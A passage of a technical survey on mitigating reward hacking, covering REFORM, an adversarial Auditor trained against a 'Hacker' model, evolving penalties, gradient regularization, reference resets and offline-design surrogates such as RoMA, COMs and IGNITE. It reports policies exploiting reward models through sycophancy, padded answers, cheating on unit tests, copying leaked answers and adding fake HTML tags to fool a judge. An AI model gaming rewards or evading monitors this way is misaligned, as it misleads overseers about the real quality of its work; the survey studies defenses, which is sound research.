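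Tamber and colleagues tracked KL divergence. They trained reward models on text with typing errors, word swaps and inserted sentences, adding a penalty whenever the altered text outscored the original. They also trained on worst-case perturbations of the token vectors. With a KL weight of 0.02, a judge preferred the resulting policy in 46.1% of comparisons and a policy trained on an ordinary reward model in 39.9%, even though the new policy had moved less far from the reference model. This comes closest to testing a policy trained on a language reward model with smoothed token vectors, but the token-vector perturbations were only one of four components, so their share of the gain is unknown.

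### REFORM

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), labels each answer according to which of two policies wrote it, without using disagreement. The first policy is trained on the preference data and tends to write acceptable answers. At each step, REFORM considers this policy's five most probable next tokens and picks the one that gives the unfinished answer the lowest reward, with an extra term for fluency. The second policy is trained on reversed preferences and writes unacceptable answers in the same way, except that REFORM chooses tokens for high reward.

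REFORM keeps an acceptable answer if it scores below the original rejected response, and an unacceptable one if it scores above the original preferred response. In one case, a user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a financial institution. A refusal with erratic capital letters scored −1.2, while an answer that described methods scored 2.1. Adv-RM searches only for responses that score too highly, so it would not look for a refusal that scores too low.

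Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of comparisons that the reward model already fit best, which enlarged the dataset by about 10%. They then retrained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on two safety datasets. The new models generally lost less accuracy when the test responses contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but not when harmful words were capitalized. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but these differences are too small to be reliable with 512 test comparisons each. Fine-tuning the existing model on only the new examples, instead of retraining it, reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to chance.

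With REFORM's reward models, best-of-16 sampling and two training algorithms produced slightly less harmful answers that were about as fluent. But the reinforcement-learning run stopped early, so it does not show whether REFORM delays reward hacking as Adv-RM does. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that their reward models are robust in general, because no search of this kind can generate every failure.

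### Adversarial Reward Auditing

A reward model can also stay as it is while a separate classifier blocks rewards for exploitation. In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, this classifier is the Auditor, a small network that reads the reward model's last hidden state and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. A language model called the Hacker trains to obtain high rewards without alerting it, while the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest responses. Once this contest is over, the Auditor's parameters stay fixed and an ordinary policy trains on the reward

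$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R_\theta(x,y)\,A(x,y)^\gamma$$

with $\gamma$ equal to 2 or 3. In a test on responses with similarly high rewards, the Auditor's average was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a response at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. The formula requires positive rewards, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it.

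Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploitation: agreeing with users who are wrong (sycophancy), writing needlessly long answers, and cheating on the unit tests for a program. They also retrained a reward model on the Hacker's responses, which shows how much the new data achieves without the Auditor. These are the results for policies based on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Test cheating | Programs correct |
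|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM helped with all three, but much of the exploitation remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute what remained to biases that its two reward models share, as the variance formula would predict. Retraining on the Hacker's responses reversed less than half of the rise in test cheating, while the Auditor reversed almost three quarters.

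They attribute this gap to the difference between a one-time repair and continuous checking. However, the Auditor does not learn during policy training either, so something else must account for at least part of its advantage. It was trained against a Hacker that kept adapting, and its examples of good responses had passed checks against task-specific measures of quality. It can also use information in the hidden state that the reward model's output layer discards. *HARVE* (2026) uses the same information without an extra classifier. It finds directions in the hidden states that separate hacked responses from good ones and removes the corresponding part of the output layer's weights. This sets the reward's slope to zero in a few chosen directions, which is closer to smoothing than anything in Adv-RM. HARVE beat fine-tuning on a benchmark of 13 hacking patterns.

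### Do repaired weaknesses reappear elsewhere?

When Adv-RM's search finds nothing more after two rounds, a search with a different adversary, second model or amount of training still might. Tamber and colleagues found that protection against one type of attack often fails to carry over to others. For reward models, stronger training on worst-case perturbations of token vectors made word-swap attacks harder but did not reduce the success of inserted sentences. Similarly, when the Auditor was trained on sycophancy, it recognized needlessly long answers fairly well but was only slightly better than chance at recognizing test cheating.

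*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers trained a policy to reply to patients in counselling conversations and listed the habits it developed to increase its reward, such as beginning about 60% of its replies with "Okay". They then added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured a response with none of the listed habits over one with at least one, and retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000. A new policy exploited the retrained model too. Its score on an outside benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of its habits were different from the earlier ones. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so it did not reveal the problem. Baldo and colleagues retrained only once and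 took their examples from an ordinary policy, so more rounds with a dedicated adversary might have worked better.

Go gives some idea of what more rounds can achieve. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, for nine rounds against adversaries that exploit its blind spots. The final version usually beat the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version, won 81% of its games against it. The new adversary used a variant of the original attack, which people easily learn to counter. KataGo had learned to counter the attacks it trained against without learning what they had in common. Wrong labels cannot explain this failure, because the winner of a Go game is never in doubt.

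In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on reward functions that had been corrected using human-style feedback performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance got worse when the policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. A repair may therefore hold only for about as much optimization as was used to find the faults.

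Baldo and colleagues respond by continuing the search while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model inspects 32 recent responses for habits that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a penalty for at most one new habit. A judge then applies all current penalties to every response. Late in training, the counselling policy scored 3.84 on the outside benchmark with the penalties, against 3.39 with the reward model alone. It also did better with the penalties than without them when trained with the retrained reward model. The method can only penalize a habit after it has appeared in several responses, because the language model can't identify it sooner.

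## Steering the policy towards flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy learns from it. They assume that a reward model is more accurate in some high-scoring regions than in others, and try to steer training towards the accurate ones. Ideally, the policy would maximize its reward minus the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of the policy's own current responses. Measuring that loss would take new human comparisons at every step, so they replace it with the squared norm of the policy gradient, which training can estimate without new labels:

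$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's parameters, $J$ is its average learned reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This method, called gradient regularization, favors policy parameters around which $J$ is flat.

### Why a flat optimum might be an accurate one

The argument begins with the claim that the penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where a small change in the parameters barely lowers the reward. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so the penalty has to act before the policy gets there. If the reward at distance $x$ from a peak is $cx^2/2$ below the top, the squared gradient is $c^2x^2$. At $x = 0.1$ that is 1 for a sharp peak with $c = 10$ and 0.0001 for a flat one with $c = 0.1$. Training on sampled responses keeps moving the policy around the top, so a sharp peak continues to incur a larger penalty.

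The next step connects flatness in the parameters to robustness in the responses. It treats a response as a list of numbers, equal to a mean that the parameters control plus normally distributed noise $Z$ of fixed spread. Suppose that shifting the mean by up to $D$ lowers the average reward by at most $\ell$, and that the learned reward's slope changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance. The slope at the mean response is then at most

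$$G = \frac{\ell}{D} + \frac{\kappa D}{2} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

Two responses form a sharp pair if they lie within $\delta$ of each other but their scores differ by more than $K$. This requires a slope above $K/\delta$ somewhere between them, which cannot occur within a distance $r = (K/\delta - G)/\kappa$ of the mean. At least one of the two responses must therefore lie farther than $r$ from the mean, so the probability $P$ that two sampled responses form a sharp pair is at most $2\Pr(\|Z\| > r)$. For example, with $K = 2$, $\delta = D = \kappa = 1$, and one-dimensional noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a maximum with $\ell = 0.1$ has $G$ of about 1 and $P$ of at most 9%. At a less flat maximum with $\ell = 0.5$, the bound on $P$ rises to 46%.

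The guarantee requires that $D$ not be too small, but Ackermann and colleagues prove only that it is not too large. If moving through the whole flat region of parameters shifts the mean response by only 0.01, then $\ell/D$ is 10 even for $\ell = 0.1$, and the bound rules out nothing. The bound also fails when $\kappa$ is large, as it would be for a reward model with a narrow spike. With $\kappa = 5$ in the example, $G$ exceeds $K/\delta$.

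The last step shows that sharp pairs make the reward model inaccurate. If the true reward has Lipschitz constant $L$, and $K > L\delta$, then the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

With $K = 2$ and $L\delta = 0.1$, annotators would prefer one response of a sharp pair at most 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's scores imply a rate of at least 88.1%. This gap of at least 0.356 adds at least $2 \times 0.356^2 \approx 0.25$ to the loss on the pair. If 20% of the policy's pairs are sharp, the average excess loss is at least 0.05. For comparison, guessing 50% on every pair gives a loss of 0.69.

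This inequality gives only a lower bound on the excess loss, so removing sharp pairs lowers the bound but need not lower the loss itself. A reward model that gives every response the same score has no sharp pairs, yet its excess loss is 0.33 on pairs whose true rewards differ by 2. A broad but wrong trend in the scores, such as a preference for length, also produces no sharp pairs between similar texts. The theorem therefore does not protect against the flat but wrong regions that Ackermann and colleagues warn of. They also acknowledge that the proof assumes continuous responses, while language models produce discrete text, so the case for using the method on text rests on experiments.

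### Computing the penalty

The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with two ordinary gradients of the loss $-J$, one at the current parameters and one a small step $\varepsilon$ away in the direction that makes the loss worse:

$$g_1 = -\nabla_\phi J(\phi), \qquad g_2 = -\nabla_\phi J(\phi+\varepsilon g_1), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\Big(g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2-g_1)\Big)$$

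Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. This update follows their pseudocode, while their formula halves the correction term. They set $\varepsilon = 0.001$ throughout, and in the mathematics experiments they also set $\gamma = 0.001$. The two $g_1$ terms then cancel, which leaves a step along $g_2$ alone. This is sharpness-aware minimization, except that the size of the perturbation depends on that of the gradient.

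The second gradient takes another forward and backward pass, but it reuses the responses already generated. On eight GPUs, it lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so each training step became about 1% longer. Sampling new responses for the second gradient would nearly double the running time. In single-seed tests on summarization, it also produced a worse policy, with a best win rate of 53.0%, compared with 58.4% when the responses were reused.

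### Resetting the reference policy

Ordinary gradient descent already slightly favours regions with small gradients. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reference resets increase this effect. A reset replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, and training continues from there. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used resets to recover long training runs when scores on programming problems dropped or the KL divergence suddenly rose. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset every 200 steps. They found that the gradient norm fell substantially only after the reward had levelled off, so training has to continue past that point before each reset.

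Resets also loosen the KL penalty, which could explain their effect more simply. If every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\,e^{k\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the initial policy. A single round with the weaker weight $\beta/k$ has the same optimum, so five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ should match one at $\beta = 0.06$. In the experiment, the learned rewards were indeed similar at that stage, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed KL weight matched the resets when Ackermann and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL distance from the initial policy. Lowering the weight to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much. A looser penalty is therefore not the whole explanation.

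The evidence that flatness makes the difference is more indirect. During a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient norm rose at the start of each round and fell once the reward had stabilized. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses and the sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the parameters, fell with it. All three might fall simply because training stabilizes within each round. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains resets differently, in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the reference policy gives to good responses.

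The experiments used a standard task of summarizing Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. These are the percentages of summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summaries:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Fixed KL reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
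| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped three of the four models, and the smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. Ackermann and colleagues do not report variation between seeds. Resets need many more training steps. Using 400 steps per round worked better than 200 but took too long to be practical. Resets made little difference to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

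The explicit gradient penalty did less well on this task. With Pythia 1B, its best single run reached 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets, although the runs may have differed in length. If resets worked only by keeping the gradient small, penalizing the gradient directly should have produced more of their benefit.

### Gradient regularization instead of a KL penalty

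The explicit penalty performed better on AlpacaFarm and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On GSM8K the reward came either from a program that checks the answer or from a language-model judge, with additional points for formatting in both cases. The table shows win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, in percent, for Qwen2.5 models:

| | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
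|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final policies, so the test can detect exploitation of the reward model but not of GPT-4.1 Nano's own biases. The largest gain, at 3 billion parameters, comes from a single run. Extra tuning doesn't explain it, since Ackermann and colleagues tried two KL weights at that size and only one value of $\gamma$. At 1.5 billion parameters, they repeated the whole process three times, including training the reward model, and gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points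 each time. With the most accurate of the three reward models, however, resets did better than either (42.4%, against 40.2% for gradient regularization). Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best win rate during training, so the scores do not compare policies at equal KL distances.

The GSM8K judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was given the correct answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5. Without regularization, policies learned to raise their grades by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Gradient regularization preserved most of the accuracy that the same model achieved when a program checked its answers. Results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy are averages of three seeds, while each result for the larger policy comes from a single run. Ackermann and colleagues reused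 the KL weight and $\gamma$ from their earlier experiments without tuning them for mathematics, so a better KL weight might narrow the gap.

Some of the benefit has little to do with false rewards. Gradient regularization gained 3 to 4 points over no regularization even when a program checked the answers. On the harder MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with it and 54.8% without. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularization and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. The program marks those answers correctly, so this neglect of hard questions is closer to uneven learning than to exploitation, although Ackermann and colleagues count it as reward hacking. The much larger gains of 20 and 66 points with the judge are better evidence that the method reduces exploitation.

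They also measured the reward model's accuracy directly while training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on the summarization task. Strong gradient regularization lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its initial value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did. The reward model thus ranked the policy's responses better than the kind it was trained on. However, they measured the total loss rather than the excess loss in the theorem, so part of the drop could come from responses that differ more in quality and are easier to rank.

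### The gradient norm as a warning sign

In the unregularized GSM8K run with the judge, the gradient norm rose just as true accuracy began to collapse. Such a warning sign would be useful because it needs no gold reward. But a low gradient norm does not guarantee that training is going well, since the norm can be low either because the policy has little left to learn from the reward or because learning is slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the RLHF objective is flat whenever the reward model gives the policy's responses similar scores, however accurate those scores are.

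Gradient size also does little to distinguish individual responses that exploit a flaw in the reward from those that don't. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed the gradient that would make a model more likely to repeat each of its responses. Early in training on mathematics problems with leaked answers, this gradient had an average norm of 0.23 for responses that exploited the leak and 0.24 for other responses. Its direction was more informative. When Wang and colleagues compressed the gradients, scaled them to equal length and sorted them into two clusters, they identified exploitation with an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.16 once almost all responses used the leak. These results do not contradict the pattern in the GSM8K run, because that pattern concerns the policy as a whole and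 the gradient used here does not involve the reward.

### Other ways of seeking flatness

Work on flat policies in 2026 has had several aims besides preventing reward hacking. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) applied sharpness-aware minimization to preserve the variety of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. Across three training algorithms and two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same. With three seeds per setting, many of the differences are within the margin of error. Random changes to the parameters raised the training loss by 0.06 after flat training and by 0.44 after ordinary training, so the method found a flatter region. The rewards came from checking final answers, which again suggests that flatness has benefits unrelated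 to exploitation. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same technique to DPO.

As the earlier two-weight network showed, flatness in the parameters can change while the outputs stay the same. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) avoids this problem by looking for a policy for which all policies within a given KL divergence also earn high reward. It aims to preserve good behaviour when someone later fine-tunes the model. This kind of flatness is also closer to what the theory of Ackermann and colleagues requires, because it concerns changes in the responses.

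### Loopholes in flat regions

An outside test found that gradient regularization delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer, then tested it on problems without the leak:

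| | Best score | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

The last row is their own method. It trains the model briefly on clean examples, finds the main directions in which the weights move, and restricts reinforcement learning to those directions. They object that gradient regularization controls the size of updates but not whether the updates point towards the intended task. The comparison between methods is less informative than the collapse, because their method has the advantage of clean training data and they do not report how they chose the strength of the gradient penalty.

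One would expect this collapse from a loophole in a flat region. A policy that always copies the leaked answer earns full reward on every problem, and small changes to its parameters are unlikely to stop it from copying. Once all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the policy gradient and the penalty are both zero. The leaked answers look like an example of a reward with flat but wrong maxima, though Deng and colleagues did not measure flatness. Ackermann and colleagues say they know of no such reward. The conference listing for their paper still has an earlier title, *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The current version replaces "prevents" with "mitigates", which fits this result better.

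Even without regularization, the effect of a loophole on training depends on how widely it works. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, training reduced the share of rewarded answers that were wrong by about 10 percentage points, because the checker kept penalizing the same answer on other problems. When one wrong answer worked on every problem, the share rose by 60 points at the same learning rate. With the narrow loopholes, a strong KL penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it held the policy to the initial model's mixture of right and wrong answers. The loophole that worked on every problem most needed a defence, but the paper did not test gradient regularization.

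## Smoothed surrogates in offline design

Smoothing is most likely to work in offline design, because the search follows the surrogate's gradient, which can lead it up a narrow false peak, and because many designs are lists of numbers with a natural distance between them. RoMA, the method of Yu and colleagues, smooths a surrogate in both its inputs and its weights. Its original results were good, but later tests have been much less favourable.

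### How RoMA works

RoMA first trains the surrogate to predict each measured value $v$ from a noisy copy of its design $x$, even after the worst small change to the weights:

$$\min_\phi\ \max_{\tilde\phi\in B(\phi)}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,v)\sim D,\ \xi}\big[(f_{\tilde\phi}(x+\xi)-v)^2\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is Gaussian noise, and $B(\phi)$ contains every setting of the weights in which each layer differs from $\phi$ by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its norm. Yu and colleagues use the largest $\varepsilon$ at which training stays stable, which was 0.0005 on three tasks and 0.005 on the other three. The noise acts as a gradient penalty at the measured designs, as in Bishop's formula, and the weight changes make the fit less sensitive to small changes in the parameters. Random noise made training much more stable than worst-case changes to the input did.

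This stage smooths the surrogate only near the data, which the search soon leaves. Before each step, RoMA therefore readjusts the weights to flatten the surrogate at the current design $x_t$:

$$\phi_t = \arg\min_{\tilde\phi\in B(\phi)}\ \|\nabla_x f_{\tilde\phi}(x_t)\| + \alpha\big(f_{\tilde\phi}(x_t)-f_{\phi_{t-1}}(x_t)\big)^2$$

The second term, with $\alpha = 1$, keeps the prediction close to its previous value. If a change of weights cuts the slope from 5 to 3 and moves the prediction by 1, the total falls from 5 to 4 and the change is worthwhile. If the same cut moves the prediction by 2, the total rises to 7. The new weights must stay inside $B(\phi)$, where the first stage has already ensured that even the worst-fitting weights fit the data acceptably. The search then moves the design along the gradient of the adjusted surrogate and repeats the procedure 300 times.

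RoMA thus limits the slope at one point at a time. A spike that begins just beyond $x_t$ does not affect the gradient at $x_t$. Each step also climbs a slightly different surrogate, so the error bound for a function with a known Lipschitz constant does not apply. Smaller gradients do not much reduce how far the search moves, because RoMA updates designs with Adam, which rescales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradient. The adjustment therefore has to work mainly by changing the search direction.

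A separate rule does limit how far the search goes. RoMA shrinks the step size $\eta_t$ as the predicted value rises above the starting value $v_0$:

$$\eta_t = \eta_0\Big(1-\frac{f_{\phi_t}(x_t)-v_0}{N s}\Big)$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured values and $N$ is at least 4. With $N = 4$, the search halts once the surrogate predicts an improvement of four standard deviations. This restrains exploitation of broad wrong trends as well as narrow peaks, and it has nothing to do with slope. The ablations of Yu and colleagues do not isolate its effect.

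Discrete designs need an extra step because a gradient search can't adjust them directly. In one task, the design is a protein, a string of 238 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds. RoMA trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that turns the string into 32 numbers and back. The surrogate and the search work on those numbers, and the decoder then picks the most probable amino acid at each position. The surrogate is smooth with respect to the 32 numbers, but a small change in them may change several amino acids or none. Smoothness helps only if the encoder has placed proteins of similar quality close together.

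### RoMA's original results

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard benchmark for offline design. Each task includes a set of measured designs and an evaluator that the optimizer may not query. Yu and colleagues used six tasks from an early version, in which the designs are fluorescent proteins, drug molecules, superconductors, the 5,126 weights of a controller for the Hopper robot, and the bodies of two four-legged robots, Ant and D'Kitty. Each method proposes 128 designs and receives the score of the best one. NEMO is Fu and Levine's method, and COMs is the conservative method described below.

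| | Best in data | Gradient ascent | COMs | NEMO | RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 3.152 | 2.894 | 3.305 | 3.359 | 3.357 |
| Molecule | 6.558 | 6.636 | 6.876 | 6.682 | 6.890 |
| Superconductor | 73.9 | 89.6 | 110.0 | 127.0 | 103.9 |
| Hopper | 1,362 | 1,051 | 2,396 | 2,130 | 2,467 |
| Ant | 108.5 | 399.9 | 378.8 | 393.7 | 468.5 |
| D'Kitty | 215.9 | 390.7 | 341.4 | 431.6 | 384.3 |
| Normalized average | 1.000 | 1.237 | 1.589 | 1.687 | 1.705 |

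The average rescales each task so that the worst design in the data scores 0 and the best scores 1. RoMA clearly beats plain gradient ascent, but it leads NEMO by only 0.018, and each wins three tasks. Yu and colleagues count RoMA among the best methods on four tasks because they include any score within one standard deviation of the top. That rule adds D'Kitty, where three other methods had higher averages. The gain on Ant well exceeds the spread between runs, which was about 13 for RoMA and 5 for gradient ascent.

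RoMA's typical proposals improved more than its best ones. The median of its 128 designs had a normalized average of 1.103, compared with 0.960 for NEMO and 0.862 for gradient ascent. On the superconductor task, about 30% of its proposals beat the best design in the data. One would expect this if smoothing kept more searches away from false peaks.

RoMA's ablation tests all used Hopper. Input noise alone did worst, adding weight changes during training helped considerably, and readjusting the weights during the search helped further. RoMA scored 2,467 with both terms of the readjustment, 2,183 with the slope term alone, and 2,082 with the consistency term alone. The spread between runs was 330 to 414, so with 16 runs per version these differences are probably larger than chance would produce, though not by much. Lowering the slope at the current design seems to help, at least on this task.

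### COMs, the conservative alternative

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* lowers the surrogate's predictions where the optimizer is likely to go. During training, COMs runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from measured designs and collects the designs $\mu$ that it reaches. It then minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f_\phi(x)-v)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[f_\phi(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[f_\phi(x)\big]\Big)$$

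The second part pushes predictions down at the designs in $\mu$ and up at the measured ones. COMs resembles adversarial training, but nobody measures the designs it finds, so it lowers the predictions for good designs along with bad ones. Training adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the gap between the two average predictions below a limit $\tau$. On continuous tasks $\tau$ is 0.5 after rescaling the objective, so the average predicted gain over the data should be at most 0.5. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training lowered the predictions.

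The proof that COMs does not overestimate on average assumes that both the true objective and the surrogate have limited slopes, but the method does not enforce this. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* also argues against relying on smoothness, since the true objective may be rough. In the paper's tests on seven tasks, COMs averaged 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for gradient ascent on the mean of several surrogates.

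### IGNITE and BOSS

Two later methods add a penalty to an existing optimizer instead of replacing it. Both limit how much the surrogate's average prediction over the data, $h(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f_\phi(x)]$, changes when its weights change.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, call the first method IGNITE. It defines a surrogate's sharpness as

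$$R(\phi) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\big|h(\phi+\delta)-h(\phi)\big| \;\approx\; \rho\,\|\nabla_\phi h(\phi)\|$$

and requires this to be at most $\varepsilon$. With their settings, $\rho = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the gradient norm may not exceed 2. Training enforces the limit with a weight $\lambda$ that rises while the surrogate is too sharp and falls otherwise:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\big(\nabla L(\phi) + \lambda\rho\,\nabla\|\nabla h(\phi)\|\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta_\lambda\big(\rho\,\|\nabla h(\phi)\|-\varepsilon\big)$$

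Here $L$ is the surrogate's ordinary training loss. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.01, and if the gradient norm is 4 and $\eta_\lambda = 0.001$, each step adds 0.0001 to it. As in gradient regularization of policies, a second gradient at slightly shifted weights replaces the compute-intensive second derivatives.

IGNITE is based on the idea that the true objective may correspond to weights close to the trained ones. If it does, and predictions hardly change within that distance, the surrogate must be nearly right. But the constraint covers only the average prediction, so changes at different designs can cancel. For example, suppose the surrogate is $f(x) = wx$ and the two measured designs are $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. The average prediction is zero for every $w$, so the sharpness is zero whether the slope is 1 or 1,000. The same cancellation occurs for any linear surrogate whose inputs have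 been shifted to average zero, a routine step in preparing data.

Dao and colleagues prove that low sharpness on the data implies low sharpness on unseen designs, up to an error term. The theorem assumes that the average prediction curves upwards in every direction of weight space. Ordinary regression networks violate this assumption, because their output is linear in the weights of the last layer and so has no curvature in those directions. Dao and colleagues give an example surrogate to show that the assumption can hold, but it violates the assumption too. Its curvature comes from a term of the form $\sqrt{\phi^\top A\phi}$, which doubles when every weight doubles. The term is therefore linear along that direction and has zero curvature there.

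The error term also grows with the number of weights relative to the number of designs. A network of the size used in COMs has about 4.3 million weights, and the Ant task has 25,009 designs. The square root of that ratio is about 13, far larger than the range of 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes for outputs. Even a tighter bound would cover only unseen designs from the same distribution as the data, and an optimizer's proposals do not come from that distribution.

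Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to 11 optimizers on four tasks. Two used the robot bodies, and the other two, TF-Bind-8 and TF-Bind-10, involved finding short DNA sequences that bind strongly to a particular protein. Scores improved in 35 of the 44 comparisons, by 1.91% on average and 9.6% at most. These percentages are points of normalized score. On Ant, for example, adding IGNITE to gradient ascent on the lowest prediction of several surrogates raised the score from 0.385 to 0.468, which the table lists as 8.3% although the relative gain is 22%. Across all 44 comparisons, the average change was 1.5 points and the median was 0.5.

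Most of the gains are small compared with the spread between runs. On Ant, only one of the eleven exceeded the unregularized optimizer's standard deviation. COMs, for example, rose from 0.897 to 0.901, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging over 16 runs reduces the uncertainty, but a change of 0.004 is still well within it.

IGNITE's record of 35 gains and four losses is better evidence that it has an effect. However, Dao and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ using true scores on Ant and TF-Bind-10, two of the four tasks in the comparison, which someone with only offline data could not have done. Values of $\varepsilon$ well above or below 0.1 made some results worse than no regularization.

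It is also unclear whether reduced sharpness produces the gains. On D'Kitty, where IGNITE made its largest improvement, 9.6 points, ordinary sharpness-aware minimization gained 7.9 and two simple penalties on the size of the weights gained 5.2 and 4.2. On TF-Bind-10, IGNITE cut the sharpness at the proposed designs by about 40% for two optimizers, but one gained 3.5 points and the other 0.2.

BOSS, the earlier method, comes from Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*. It measures the probability that random noise $\gamma$ in the weights changes the average prediction by at least a threshold $a$:

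$$S(\phi) = \Pr_{\gamma\sim N(m,\,s^2 I)}\big(|h(\phi+\gamma)-h(\phi)|\ge a\big)$$

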